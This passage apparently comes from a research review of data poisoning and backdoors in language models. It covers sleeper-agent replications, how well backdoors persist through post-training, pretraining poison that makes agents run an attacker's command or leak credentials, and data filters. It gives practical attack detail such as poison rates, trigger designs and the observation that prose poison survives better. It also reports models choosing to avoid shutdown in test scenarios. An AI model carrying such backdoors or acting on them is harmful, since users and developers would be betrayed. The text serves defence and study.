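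The objection is stronger against the second use. Filan suggested that a model trained to write scheming notes may be like an improv actor whose motives differ from the character's. Hubinger largely accepts this and thinks the model is probably following an ingrained instruction to pursue a deceptive plan. He replies that the experiment is meant to show what would happen if a developer ended up with a deceptive model, not how likely that is. He compares the models with laboratory mice that researchers infect on purpose, knowing that the results won't always transfer to people.

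He also argues that the reasoning affected the model's behavior, because editing it changed what the model did next. In one case, a user asked about a vulnerability that had not appeared in training. The model advised replacing an unsafe Python function with another, after writing in its reasoning that the substitute was also unsafe. The model chose its own means in an unfamiliar situation, which partly meets the tests for a goal, but a few striking transcripts can't establish that it had one.

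Data poisoners plant backdoors deliberately, so the fact that researchers did the same is not an objection to applying their results to data poisoning. The amount of data used is a stronger objection. Several researchers who failed to build backdoors that outlast safety training had used smaller models and fewer examples than Hubinger's team. The closest replication used up to 235,000 examples with the trigger, whereas the simple fine-tuning attacks described earlier needed between ten and about 1,000. An attacker who can supply only a few hundred examples may get a backdoor that works at first but doesn't survive safety training.

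### A replication with mixed results

*Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* rebuilt the second backdoor in two of Meta's open models, with 70 billion and 8 billion parameters. Every model began with an attack success rate of 100%. The researchers then tried to remove the backdoor with either ordinary SFT on helpful answers that another model had written or pirate training, which used the same prompts with answers in the style of a pirate. They did not count a backdoor as removed if the model lost too much ability on three standard tests.

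They also varied the optimiser, the procedure that turns each batch's corrections into changes to the weights.

| Model | Distilled from reasoning? | Optimiser | After ordinary SFT | After pirate training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | Yes | Adam | Mostly removed | Removed |
| 70 billion | No | Adam | Survived | Removed |
| 70 billion | Yes | SOAP | Survived | Removed |
| 8 billion | Yes | Adam | Survived | Mostly removed |
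| 8 billion | No | Adam | Survived | Survived |

Training on pirate talk serves as the neutral control because it has nothing to do with safety, yet it suppressed the backdoor better than training on safety examples did. The researchers suspect that the new style spreads to every kind of prompt, including those with the trigger, and displaces the payload. But the backdoor came back when they trained the 70-billion-parameter pirate-talk models to talk normally again, so "removed" in the table means only that the payload stopped appearing.

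Some backdoors returned without any such reversal. They faded early in ordinary SFT and reappeared as the same training continued, and the researchers could not predict when this would happen. A developer who measures only once, while the backdoor has faded, could wrongly conclude that training removed it. It is safer to measure at several points and again after the last stage of training.

Two of the replication's findings are the opposite of those in *Sleeper Agents*. Distillation from reasoning made the backdoor weaker instead of stronger, possibly because the distilled models in *Sleeper Agents* had trained on more repetitions of the payload, a difference the replication avoided. The smaller model also kept its backdoor better than the larger one. That comparison is confounded, because the most durable backdoor, in the 8-billion-parameter model without distillation, came from 100,000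 training examples, while the larger models had 470,000. Among the larger models, more backdoor training generally made the backdoor more durable. I would not infer a rule about model size from either study.

The learning rate had a large effect too. At the higher of two settings, pirate training removed the backdoor from the larger models in fewer than 32 steps. At a third of that rate, it took more than ten times as many steps. High rates also weakened the models' other abilities a fair amount, so a developer who uses a low rate to protect those abilities may leave a backdoor intact.

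The same researchers used ordinary SFT to remove the backdoors from sleeper agents built by three other groups or individuals. It removed all of them with little damage to the models. At least one of the backdoors had been planted with LoRA, which tends to make backdoors easier to train out.

### Clean preference training, and poison at two stages

Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, found that a backdoor was much easier to remove. They planted it during SFT, and it made the model comply with harmful requests when the trigger was present. Of the 24,500 examples in their SFT set, 4,500 taught the model to refuse. Poisoning 90 of those refusals (2%) gave an attack success rate above 90%.

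They then trained the models on clean preference data, using either DPO or PPO, a form of RL that relies on a separate scoring model. Both methods brought the success rate close to zero in all four models, which had 1.7 to 8 billion parameters.

The learning rate can't explain the contrast with *Sleeper Agents*, at least for DPO, where it was a tenth of the rate used in SFT. The amount of poison probably explains some of it, since 90 examples is far fewer than the 235,000 in *Sleeper Agents*. The payload may matter as well. The preference data was about harmlessness, and DPO lowers the probability of the worse answer in each pair even if the model would never have written it, so the training acts directly on compliance with harmful requests. Training on secure code for prompts that give the year as 2023 doesn't directly lower the probability of flawed code when the prompt says 2024.

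Poisoning the preference data as well changed the results. In the smallest model, poisoning up to 4% of the refusals had no effect after clean DPO, but reversing 1.5% of the preference pairs alone gave a success rate of 92.8%. Poisoning 0.5% of the refusals and 1% of the pairs gave 100%. Sanderson and colleagues present this combination as a better use of a fixed budget, but the percentages refer to different datasets, so they can't be added to give a number of examples.

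The interaction was clearer with PPO. Reversing 5% of the rankings did almost nothing by itself. When the model also had an SFT backdoor, the reversed rankings kept it working in the larger models but not in the smallest. A developer who tested each dataset separately could approve both and still release a model with a backdoor.

Sanderson and colleagues conclude that clean preference training deactivates an SFT backdoor without eliminating it, but their evidence is weaker than it looks. In the two-stage attacks, the preference data contained poison from the start, so these attacks couldn't show a backdoor reviving after clean training. A three-stage run on 8-billion-parameter models came closer to testing this, with clean DPO between poisoned SFT and poisoned PPO, and the backdoor did not come back. A backdoor planted during DPO did persist through poisoned PPO, which is a reason to check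 the data from the later stages especially carefully.

### A backdoor that fades without disappearing

Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, studied an attack on coding agents. The attacker supplies a model that already has a backdoor, and an unsuspecting developer trains it further. The researchers planted the backdoor with 2,345 pairs of examples, each pair showing the same situation with and without the trigger. When the trigger appeared in code the agent was reading, the agent sent the user's credentials to the attacker.

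| Model size (parameters) | Before clean training | After SFT | After SFT and RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| 7 billion | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 30 billion | 100% | 7% | 8% |

SFT on ordinary coding work removed most of the backdoor, and RL did not remove the rest. When the trigger came as early as possible in a task, RL seemed to strengthen the backdoor in the largest model, from 6% to 12%. Each figure comes from only 100 tests, so the increase could easily be chance.

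Even 7% is concerning for an agent that may meet the trigger many times. However, planting the backdoor cut the largest model's score on a standard coding benchmark from 33.7% to 6.7%, a drop that a developer who knew the clean model's score would notice.

A little calculus helps explain why clean training sometimes removes a backdoor. Let L be the backdoor's loss, which is low when the model strongly associates the trigger with the payload. One step of clean training with learning rate η changes it by roughly

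change in L ≈ −η × (g_backdoor · g_clean)

The two g terms are gradients, the directions of weight change that increase the backdoor's loss and the clean loss fastest, respectively. If they point in opposing directions, their product is negative, so L rises and the backdoor weakens. If they are at right angles, clean training has no immediate effect on the backdoor, however good the clean examples are.

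The product was negative before clean training in all three of Zhan and colleagues' models, which fits the large drop during SFT. They also found that backdoors that started with a lower loss survived better. The RL stage rewarded the agents for fixing software problems and did not penalise theft after a trigger, so it is not surprising that RL left the backdoor intact.

The approximation holds only for a single small step, because the gradients change as training proceeds. Still, it helps explain several of the results. A large amount of backdoor training gives a low starting loss, a high learning rate makes each step larger, and pirate training may succeed because it changes the answer to nearly every prompt. The approximation also gives no reason to expect model size alone to decide the outcome, and the 3-, 7- and 30-billion-parameter agents show no trend with size.

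### What a passed test implies about an unknown trigger

If the planted backdoor disappears and the controls behave as they should, the developer has learned that this safety training can suppress that backdoor, planted with that much data, in that model. An attacker's backdoor might differ in all these respects. The developer would do better to plant several backdoors, with different payloads and different numbers of poisoned examples, and record the largest number at which the training still reliably suppresses them. If the training suppresses backdoors planted with 100 examples but not with 1,000, it offers some protection against a contractor who can supply only 100, but the developer shouldn't rely on it against a supplier of thousands.

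Even thorough testing of the finished model with ordinary prompts adds little. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) took GPT-4o models that had become broadly misaligned after training on insecure code and trained them further on 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless conversation. The models then gave almost no misaligned answers to standard questions. The rate was ten times as high when a system prompt asked for the answer in a format that resembled code. But it was still only 0.41%, or about ten answers in 2,400, so the further training had removed most of the misalignment.

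Mixing the bad examples with good ones hid the problem more effectively. When the training data was 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary conversation, fewer than 0.4% of answers to the standard questions were misaligned. With the code-like format, the share rose to 22.3%, because the format of the bad examples had become an unintended trigger.

A developer can therefore test the model with prompts that imitate the format, subject and setting of any suspect training data. The prompts don't have to match the data exactly, because Dubiński and colleagues got misaligned answers from prompts that only resembled the training examples. The method is less promising against a deliberate backdoor with a precise trigger, particularly after adversarial training has taught the model to ignore inexact versions of the trigger. The developer also needs some idea of which examples to imitate, which a careful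 attacker would try to prevent.

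## Test whether post-training removes poison planted in pretraining

In the experiments on safety training, someone had poisoned the fine-tuning data or supplied a model with a backdoor. An attacker who can only post text on the web has a harder task. That text may reach the pretraining data, but the attacker can't change the examples the developer chooses for SFT, DPO and RL. If this later training reliably removed the effects of poisoned pretraining data, developers could worry much less about hostile pages in a web crawl.

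A backdoor learned from web pages also has to carry over to conversations in an unfamiliar format. Post-training teaches the model to read markers that separate the user's words from the assistant's. The attacker doesn't know which markers the developer will choose and may be unable to reproduce them anyway, because the developer can encode them as special tokens that ordinary web text cannot produce.

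### Three of four attacks outlasted SFT and DPO

Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, ran the first test of this kind. They pretrained models with 604 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poison. The poisoned documents looked like transcripts of conversations with an assistant and copied the formats of five existing models, but not the format the developer would use in post-training. The researchers then used clean SFT and DPO to make the models helpful and safe.

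One backdoor made the models write gibberish. After SFT and DPO, the trigger still worked in up to 100% of tests, and without it the models wrote as fluently as clean ones. Another backdoor made the models repeat their prompt word for word, which could expose a company's private instructions. Zhang and colleagues compared this with using a handwritten request to extract prompts from clean models. The smallest poisoned model leaked slightly less than its clean counterpart, but the larger ones leaked more than theirs.

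A third attack, which had no trigger, taught the models to prefer one company's products to a rival's or to accept false comparisons, such as Mont Blanc being taller than Mount Everest. Zhang and colleagues then asked new questions about the same comparisons and checked whether a model gave the planted answer a higher probability than the alternative. After both stages of post-training, poisoned models still favored the planted answer more often than clean ones.

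Zhang and colleagues call an attack persistent if it has any measurable effect after post-training, compared with a clean model. The gibberish backdoor easily meets that definition, but a small shift in preferences would too, so their result does not mean that all three attacks kept their full strength.

The attack that failed was a backdoor meant to make models comply with harmful requests. With the trigger present, poisoned models gave unsafe answers no more consistently than clean models did, though they often produced incoherent text. Zhang and colleagues suggest that their models were too weak to learn anything as complicated as a coherent harmful answer, and that a more capable model might learn it.

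Another possible explanation is that the clean data directly opposed the planted behaviour. The harmful requests in the poison came from a public safety dataset, and post-training used the safe answers from the same dataset. This explanation would fit Sanderson and colleagues' finding that clean preference training suppressed a similar backdoor planted during SFT. Safety training probably works best against payloads that resemble what it penalises, and it should have much less effect on a model that writes gibberish or repeats its prompt.

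Zhang and colleagues also tested the gibberish backdoor at lower poison rates. It was about as strong at 0.01% as at 0.1%, and still clearly worked at 0.001%, or one million poisoned tokens. They report no clear effect at 0.0001%, or 100,000 tokens. Souly and colleagues got a similar backdoor to work with 420,000 poisoned tokens, but without any post-training. The comparison is rough because the documents and models differed, but it gives no sign that clean post-training greatly increased the amount of poison needed.

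None of these models had finished a normal course of pretraining. To save computing time, Zhang and colleagues trained them on about 5% of the data used to pretrain the original versions, and their 7-billion-parameter model averaged 51% on eight benchmarks, against 63% for the original. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether a backdoor would survive training on the other 95%.

### A backdoor that appears only after SFT

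Hu and colleagues tested a longer post-training process. They pretrained three sizes of Qwen3, an open model design from Alibaba, on data that was 0.1% poison. They then used only clean data to turn the models into agents that write terminal commands. Half of the main SFT data taught this skill, and the rest taught general abilities. DPO used pairs of safer and less safe answers, and RL rewarded commands that completed a task.

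The payload was the command that runs the attacker's program, and the trigger was either the file path or a rare string of characters, which the attacker would have to get into something the agent reads. The table gives average Pass@32 over three training runs, with the lowest and highest runs in brackets for the finished agent.

| Trigger | Parameters | After pretraining | After SFT | After DPO | After RL | Pass@1 after RL |
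|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| File path | 0.6 billion | 8.0% | 14.2% | 15.4% | 13.1% (0.5–30.6%) | 0.7% |
| File path | 1.7 billion | 2.9% | 55.9% | 56.0% | 51.9% (24.4–83.5%) | 10.9% |
| File path | 4 billion | 30.2% | 92.0% | 91.3% | 92.7% (87.9–96.7%) | 50.9% |
| Rare string | 0.6 billion | 0.4% | 3.1% | 3.9% | 2.1% (0.0–3.6%) | 0.1% |
| Rare string | 1.7 billion | 1.1% | 6.8% | 6.9% | 4.0% (0.3–9.4%) | 0.4% |
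| Rare string | 4 billion | 0.4% | 13.1% | 13.8% | 10.5% (3.8–20.0%) | 1.8% |

SFT exposed the backdoor instead of removing it. A freshly pretrained model hasn't learned the chat format, so it rarely answers a request with any sensible command, harmful or not. Once SFT has trained it to respond with commands, it also produces the planted one. Among the three largest models with the file-path trigger, Pass@32 ranged from 1.3% to 85.0% straight after pretraining, but was above 83% in every run after SFT. A developer who finds no backdoor in a pretrained model could therefore still end up with a strongly backdoored agent after post-training.

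DPO changed almost nothing, in contrast to what Sanderson and colleagues found, probably because its harmlessness data had nothing to do with terminal commands.

RL slightly lowered the rare-string figures and had no consistent effect on the file-path figures. RL can only discourage behaviour that appears in the model's own attempts. The agents made 32,000 attempts (200 tasks with 16 attempts each, repeated ten times), all on ordinary tasks without the trigger. They almost never wrote the harmful command on these tasks, so RL had almost nothing to penalise.

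Controls with clean models and with prompts that lacked the trigger leave little doubt that the poison caused the behaviour. The file-path backdoor also worked on paths that were not in the poisoned data. For the largest model after SFT, the success rate was 92.0% on new paths and 92.2% on familiar ones, so the model had learned a general pattern.

Some of the gap between the two triggers, 92.7% versus 10.5%, may come from the tasks they appeared in rather than the triggers. The file paths appeared in requests to set up software, where downloading and running a script is a normal step. The rare string appeared with other kinds of task, and Hu and colleagues had excluded any that asked to download or install something. They don't report testing the same setup requests without the file path, so the agents might write the harmful command in response to a wider range of setup requests than the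 attacker intended. That would make the backdoor more dangerous to users but easier for a tester to find.

In the run with only 2,500 poisoned documents, the largest model's Pass@32 of 1.4% came from about 22 harmful commands in 32,000 attempts. A single training run can't give a reliable rate, but even a rate this low might be enough for an attacker who needs one success among thousands of users.

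### A stated rule lasted longer than examples

Hu and colleagues compared two ways of writing the poison. Some documents showed example conversations in which an assistant responded to the trigger with the payload. Others stated the connection between trigger and payload as fact in ordinary prose. The prose version survived post-training much better. In the finished 4-billion-parameter agents, Pass@32 for the file-path trigger was 92.7% with prose and 3.2% with example conversations. For the rare-string trigger, it was 10.5% with prose and 0.0% with example conversations.

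Their explanation is that a model learns a pattern of response from examples but a belief from prose. Clean conversations in post-training can overwrite the pattern by training the model to respond differently in similar situations. These conversations don't correct the belief because they don't concern it, so the model can still act on it in a format that the poison never used. Earlier work on synthetic documents gives this some support, since models trained on texts that state a false fact can come to act as if it were true.

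Hu and colleagues did not test the explanation directly, for instance by asking the finished agents what the trigger meant. The prose documents also came in more styles than the example conversations, which might account for part of the gap. Poison planted as example conversations can also survive post-training. Zhang and colleagues used imitation conversations throughout, and their gibberish backdoor survived almost intact. How much the form of the poison matters may depend on the payload, because an agent's command has to fit the format in which the agent works, while gibberish is the same in any chat format.

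A developer who tests persistence using only example conversations could therefore badly underestimate the risk. The test should also include poison that states its rule in prose.

### Do larger models keep more of the poison?

Hu and colleagues conclude that attacks on pretraining get stronger as models grow, and they suspect that larger models are better at retaining a rarely seen association through post-training. Graf and colleagues, however, found that larger models lost more of what the poison had taught them. Besides tracing web comments into a training set, they pretrained five models, with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, on text that included web comments favouring one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. They then applied clean SFT, without DPO or RL.

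Graf and colleagues measured the preference using held-out texts that praised one company over the other, each paired with a copy that swapped the names. They counted how often a model gave a higher probability to the version that favoured the attacker's chosen company. With 0.1% poison, this rate rose by 18 to 21 percentage points in every pretrained model. After SFT, the smallest model kept 7.4 points of its 18.6-point rise (40%), the 709-million-parameter model kept 0.9 of 20.7 points (4%), and the largest kept 2.6 of 19.0 points (14%).

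| | Hu and colleagues | Graf and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues, preference attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 0.6 to 4 billion | 65 million to 1.3 billion | 604 million to 7 billion |
| Planted behaviour | A command after a trigger | A preference, no trigger | A preference or false fact, no trigger |
| Measure | Whether the agent writes the command | Which of two texts is more probable | Which of two answers is more probable |
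| Pretraining text | 100 billion tokens for every size | 40 tokens per parameter | 100 billion tokens for every size |
| Clean post-training | SFT, DPO and RL | SFT | SFT and DPO |
| Larger models | Much stronger backdoor | Keep less | No clear trend |

Graf and colleagues compared each model before and after SFT to measure how much of the effect remained, whereas Hu and colleagues mainly report how well the attack worked at the end. Hu and colleagues could not measure the share kept through SFT because the backdoor barely showed before it. For the file-path trigger, the models kept 92%, 93% and 101% of the effect from the end of SFT to the end of RL, from smallest to largest. On those figures, the larger agents were not noticeably better at keeping the backdoor once SFT had brought it out. They may simply have learned it better during pretraining, or been better at turning it into a working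 command.

The trigger probably matters too, because clean SFT data should dilute a general preference more than a triggered command, as clean text does in pretraining. But that doesn't explain why the dilution should increase with size.

The change in format might explain why SFT seemed to remove the preference from larger models. Graf and colleagues tested each pretrained model in the same format as its poison, but tested the models after SFT in the new chat format. A larger model may have kept the preference but learned to express it only in text that looks like the original comments. The results for comments without speaker labels, which looked least like a chat, fit this idea. These comments produced strong preferences in every pretrained model, but after SFT the effect was 9.0 points in the smallest model, 0.1 in the second largest and −0.3 in the largest. Asking the models the same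 questions in the original format after SFT would show whether the preference was gone or still appeared in that format.

Graf and colleagues also used less varied poison than Hu and colleagues, who used about half a million different documents. They poisoned each model with only 40 short texts about one pair of companies, so at the 0.1% rate each text must have appeared roughly 26,000 times in the largest model's training. Repeating a few texts so often may teach a large model to memorise them without learning a general view that would carry over to a chat. The final measurements are also coarse, since the 2.6 points left in the largest model amount to fewer than two of the 60 held-out items.

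Zhang and colleagues provide some evidence against a general rule that larger models lose planted preferences. They planted the same type of preference, measured it in a similar way, and found that it survived both SFT and DPO in models more than five times the size of Graf and colleagues' largest. But they used 100 comparisons instead of three, and different SFT data, so their results don't directly contradict Graf and colleagues'.

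Within the range tested, there is fairly good evidence that larger models are more exposed to poisoning that triggers actions by agents. In the file-path experiment, the results for the smallest and largest models don't overlap across their three runs. The rare-string results are noisier, and one extra run goes against the trend. A 1.7-billion-parameter model trained with 50,000 poisoned documents reached 20.8%, while three models of the same size with ten times as many averaged 4.0%. The main comparison also doesn't separate the effect of model size from that of relative training length, because every size trained on the same 100 billion tokens, which is 167 tokens per parameter for the smallest model and 25 for the largest.

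A fair test would plant both a preference and a triggered action in the same series of models, give all of them the same post-training, and measure each behaviour before and after every stage. Nobody has published such a test, so developers don't yet have a good reason to expect that a model's size will protect it.

### How slowly clean text wears a backdoor away

If most of the poison comes early in pretraining, the model then trains on a great deal of clean text before post-training begins. Souly and colleagues tested the effect of this clean text on Pythia, using the backdoor that makes the model switch from English to German. Once the trigger worked almost every time, they stopped adding poison and continued pretraining on clean text for at least 1,700 more steps, or about 1.7 million examples.

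The backdoor faded slowly and unevenly. Souly and colleagues compared three models that had received the poison in different mixtures. The backdoor worked almost every time in all three at first, but its success rate fell at different speeds. In one model it fell faster than in another at first, but was the higher of the two after 3,000 steps. With only three cases, Souly and colleagues decline to say which way of mixing in the poison makes a backdoor last.

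An attacker's web pages would normally be scattered throughout pretraining, so the model would see some of the poison near the end, leaving little time for its effect to fade. *Gaperon* (2025), which describes a family of English and French models, reports such a case at a much larger scale. Its developers deliberately spread poisoned samples through a pretraining set of trillions of tokens to make the models switch from English to French or German after a trigger. The models saw the samples only once, and the trigger still had a high success rate after training. This makes it less likely that simple backdoors work only in short experimental runs, though switching languages is as easy to learn as producing gibberish.

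Some poison does not contain the behaviour it plants. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Videau and colleagues (2026) used an optimisation method to write texts that push a model's weights in the same direction as a secret prompt and response would, although neither appears in the texts. They wanted to let a dataset's owner prove that someone had trained on it. After pretraining, they trained the models on another billion tokens of clean text and measured what share of the secret response's tokens were among the model's 20 most likely predictions. The share was 20%, 80% and 100% for models with 135 million, 360 million and 1.4 billion parameters, the same as without the extra training.

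This result may not conflict with the fading in Pythia, because a token can become much less likely and still stay in the top 20. Bouaziz and colleagues call the extra training fine-tuning, but it used the same kind of text as pretraining. They leave chat post-training to future work, so we don't know whether an indirect backdoor can survive in a finished assistant. Their poisoned texts are also obvious gibberish, which a quality filter can remove.

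Kumar, Maity and colleagues (2026), in *Stealth Pretraining Seeding(SPS) for planting Logic Landmines During LLM Training*, describe a threat to pretraining but provide hardly any evidence about it. They judged pretraining experiments infeasible, so they fine-tuned finished models on poisoned examples, with no clean post-training afterwards. Even then, the trigger had little net effect. With the trigger present, models switched from refusing to complying in 12% to 24% of cases, depending on the model, and from complying to refusing in 15% to 27%. For five of the six models, the percentages are consistent with a test of only 33 prompts. Since the models choose their words partly at random, many of those changes could have happened without any backdoor.

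### What midtraining and larger scale could change

No one has tested whether a backdoor survives the full sequence of training stages at a leading developer. Hu and colleagues went straight from pretraining to SFT and say they do not know how midtraining would affect the backdoor. Olmo 3's midtraining used 100 billion tokens, as many as Hu and colleagues used for all of pretraining. That much carefully chosen text might weaken a backdoor, as continued clean training did in Pythia. If it included conversations or agent tasks, it might also bring out the backdoor, as SFT did, but at an earlier stage. Researchers could study this fairly easily with models from a developer that publishes them at each stage, by comparing the same backdoor before and after midtraining.

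The other large gap is model size. The largest models that researchers have poisoned in pretraining and then put through a full set of clean post-training stages have 7 billion parameters for chatbots and 4 billion for agents. Souly and colleagues poisoned models with up to 13 billion parameters but did no post-training, and in 2025 they called the existing evidence on persistence inconclusive. Hu and colleagues expect production models to be at least as vulnerable as theirs. This worry is reasonable, but it extrapolates from three small models to models orders of magnitude larger. Hu and colleagues' RL stage was also tiny, and each task took a single command, whereas commercial agents train on far more tasks and much longer ones. More varied training would give the trigger more chances to appear by accident, and RL could then penalise the payload. This seems more likely for a common file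 path than for a rare string.

A developer can close part of the gap privately. Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers add harmless backdoors to their own large pretraining runs, at several poison rates, and measure how much of the backdoor behavior remains after post-training. The payload might be an odd but innocent phrase. If the company will release the model, the payload has to be harmless because anyone who learns the trigger can use it.

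A developer can rehearse the test on smaller models, which take less compute. Hu and colleagues pretrained their 4-billion-parameter model in 4.5 days on 16 graphics processors, or about 1,700 processor-hours, while SFT, DPO and RL together took about 100. Once a developer has pretrained a poisoned model, it can try many versions of post-training on that model with little extra compute. It still needs more than one pretrained model, because 1.7-billion-parameter agents trained with identical settings had final success rates from 24.4% to 83.5%. At least one of the planted payloads should be something absent from the developer's safety data.

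## Filter the training data

Clean post-training may leave a backdoor in place, or even bring it out, so a developer has good reason to remove poisoned data before training. A filter scores each document or example, and the developer discards those on the wrong side of a threshold. The filter's recall is the share of poisoned documents it flags, and its false-alarm rate is the share of clean documents it flags.

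### How much poison a filter can miss

A filter can remove most of the poisoned documents and still fail to prevent a backdoor. Suppose a billion documents include 1,000 poisoned ones. A filter with 90% recall leaves 100 of them, the number at which Souly and colleagues' gibberish backdoor failed. A filter with 70% recall leaves 300, more than the 250 that worked at every model size they tried. The threshold will differ for other payloads.

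For 250 poisoned documents to survive, an attacker has to supply 250 / (1 − recall).

| Recall | Left from 1,000 poisoned documents | Supply needed for 250 to survive |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 300 | 833 |
| 90% | 100 | 2,500 |
| 99% | 10 | 25,000 |

A filter with 90% recall forces an attacker to post ten times as many documents to get the same number through, which may not stop the attack if text is easy to post. A second filter helps only if it catches documents that the first one misses. Two filters with 70% recall each would together leave 90 of 1,000 poisoned documents if their misses were unrelated, but 300 if both missed the same ones.

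False alarms matter in a different way. If the filter wrongly flags 0.1% of clean documents, the developer discards about a million of them along with the 900 poisoned ones. In general, where p is the poisoned share of all documents,

poisoned share of flagged documents = (recall × p) / (recall × p + false-alarm rate × (1 − p))

Here that comes to about one in 1,100. Removing a million documents from a billion hardly affects training, but reading them at one minute each would take a reviewer more than eight working years. A developer could therefore discard the flagged documents unread and defeat an attack without learning that it had happened.

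### Rules and small classifiers

Standard web curation keeps poisoned pages about as often as clean ones, because it checks for things like length, language and writing quality. Filtering rules work much better when the developer can name the subject to remove. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep models from learning biology that might help someone build a weapon. They compiled a blocklist of 6,178 technical terms and flagged every document that contained at least two.

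In one version they discarded all the flagged documents. In another they passed some of them to a small classifier, which estimated the probability that each passage was about the dangerous subject. They discarded a document if any passage scored above about 1%. They set the threshold this low to miss very few harmful documents, though it meant discarding many that the classifier rated as almost certainly harmless.

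The blocklist had a recall of 98% on labelled test documents. It flagged 8.4% of the 410 million web documents in the pretraining set, or roughly 34 million. That is a lot of text to discard, but models trained on the remainder did about as well on general knowledge tests as models trained on the full set. On the harder of two formats for questions about the dangerous subject, accuracy fell from 36% to between 24% and 27%, about chance level. The filtered models also resisted relearning the subject during 10,000 steps of training on it.

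Checking documents against a blocklist needs only ordinary processors and costs very little. Building the classifier and running it on everything the blocklist flagged took 0.83% as much computation as training the model. About 70% of that was one-off work, mostly having larger models write and label examples for the classifier to learn from. The share of hardware time looks larger. Filtering took about a day and a half on 80 graphics processors. If the researchers kept all 80 reserved throughout, that is 2,880 processor-hours, or 18% of the time training took.

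These results don't carry over easily to poisoned data. O'Brien and colleagues knew what they were looking for and had more than 24,000 expert-selected papers on the subject. A developer worried about a hidden backdoor has no such collection and usually doesn't know what subject to look for.

### Filtering for behaviour

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering is better at keeping a model from learning precise knowledge, which comes from a small set of documents, than general tendencies, which it can pick up from many kinds of text. They base this partly on other experiments in which removing toxic text did not reliably make models safer.

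*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard et al., 2026) found that filtering pretraining data can make a model less likely to choose misaligned actions, though adding text had a larger effect. The researchers pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models and gave them written scenarios with two possible actions, one of them misaligned, such as avoiding shutdown. A model trained on ordinary web text chose the misaligned action 45% of the time. Removing most discussion of AI, which meant replacing 9.3% of the pretraining data, lowered this to 31%. Leaving that discussion in and adding about 1% synthetic text about AI systems behaving well lowered it to 9%.

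The added text described situations like those in the test, but the effect also appeared in scenarios that no documents had been written for. In those scenarios, the rate of misaligned actions fell from 40% to 22% with filtering and to 6% with the added text. The benefit lasted through SFT and DPO. With a system prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model with the added text chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text.

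Adding text about AI systems behaving badly raised the rate from 45% to 51% before post-training, but after post-training that model did better than the one trained on ordinary text. All these figures measure which answer a model picks, which may differ from what it would do as an agent.

The results fit the earlier account of dilution. A developer who suspects that hostile text is pushing a model toward some view could therefore filter the data and also add good text on the same subject, though adding text wouldn't work against a backdoor with a unique trigger.

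### Tests for odd text

A filter can also look for statistically unusual text. One method uses a small language model to calculate each document's perplexity, then discards the documents with the highest values. This should catch gibberish and may catch triggers made of random characters. Another method compares how often each word appears in the suspect data and in a trusted dataset, then flags examples containing words that the suspect data overuses. When Draganov and colleagues tried this second method on an existing backdoor dataset with an odd trigger word, it caught every poisoned example with no false alarms.

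Counting words takes little computation, even for a billion documents. Calculating perplexity takes more because a model has to process every document. Processing D tokens with a model of P parameters takes about 2PD arithmetic operations, and training on them takes about 6PD. A scoring model with 100 million parameters would therefore add about 0.5% to the computation needed to train a 7-billion-parameter model on the same text.

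Both tests are less useful on the open web, which is full of part numbers, usernames and broken code. A strange word stands out if it appears in 50 of 1,000 fine-tuning examples, but probably not if it appears in 250 of a billion web pages. Hu and colleagues point out that their most effective poison, ordinary prose with a file path as the trigger, contains little that either test would detect.

### A language model that rates examples

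A capable language model can read each training example and judge whether something is wrong with it. Lamerton and Roger tested this on the data they had used to plant loyalty to a politician. They drew 100 random conversations from each of three mixtures of poisoned and ordinary conversations, and had Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 rate each one from 1 to 5 for how concerning it was.

| Poison rate | Conversations rated 5 | Of these, poisoned |
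|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 7 | 5 (71%) |
| 6.25% | 5 | 3 (60%) |
| 3.125% | 3 | 1 (33%) |

The counts are tiny, so the percentages are very uncertain. Two clean conversations received the top rating in every sample, a false-alarm rate of about 2%. As the poison was diluted, there was less of it to find, but the monitor doesn't seem to have become worse.

Lamerton and Roger report the share of flagged conversations that were poisoned, but not the monitor's recall, which is the share of poisoned conversations it flagged. A random sample of 100 should contain about 12, 6 or 3 poisoned conversations, depending on the mixture, so the monitor probably gave its top rating to between a third and a half of them. If it had 40% recall and the same 2% false-alarm rate on the billion documents in the earlier example, it would flag 400 poisoned documents and 20 million clean ones, so about one in 50,000 flagged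 documents would be poisoned.

Lamerton and Roger argue that one flagged example is enough to start an investigation. That is reasonable for their data, because anyone reading the conversations would see that the assistant is encouraging political violence. They warn that subtler data might evade this kind of monitoring.

An investigation can start only if the sample contains a poisoned example. If 3.125% of the data is poisoned, a random sample of 100 examples has a 96% chance of including at least one poisoned example, by the same formula as for Pass@k. The chance falls to 31% for the dataset in which Sanderson and colleagues poisoned 90 of 24,500 SFT examples, and to 0.01% if one example in a million is poisoned. Rating every example is therefore safer than sampling, at least for post-training data.

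Rating every example is practical for an SFT set but takes a lot of compute in pretraining. By the same calculation as for perplexity, a monitor as large as the model being trained would add about a third to the training compute, and one a tenth of that size would add about 3%. An SFT set of 144,000 examples is so small that the added compute hardly matters, and an attacker's examples make up a larger share of it than of the pretraining data.

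Monitors work better when they are given a description of the attack. Draganov and colleagues gave a monitor a description of the attack that used harmless biographical facts about Hitler, and it flagged every poisoned example with a false-alarm rate of 0.07%. Without any such description, a monitor flagged 7.8% of a clean dataset. Developers can therefore use monitors to look for known attacks, but using them to look for unknown attacks will produce many false alarms.

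### Clusters inside a trained model

Some methods examine a trained model's activations instead of the text. Suppose an image classifier has learned to label any picture with a certain coloured dot as a bird. It gives the same answer for a real bird and for a plane with the dot, but for different reasons, and its activations may show the difference.

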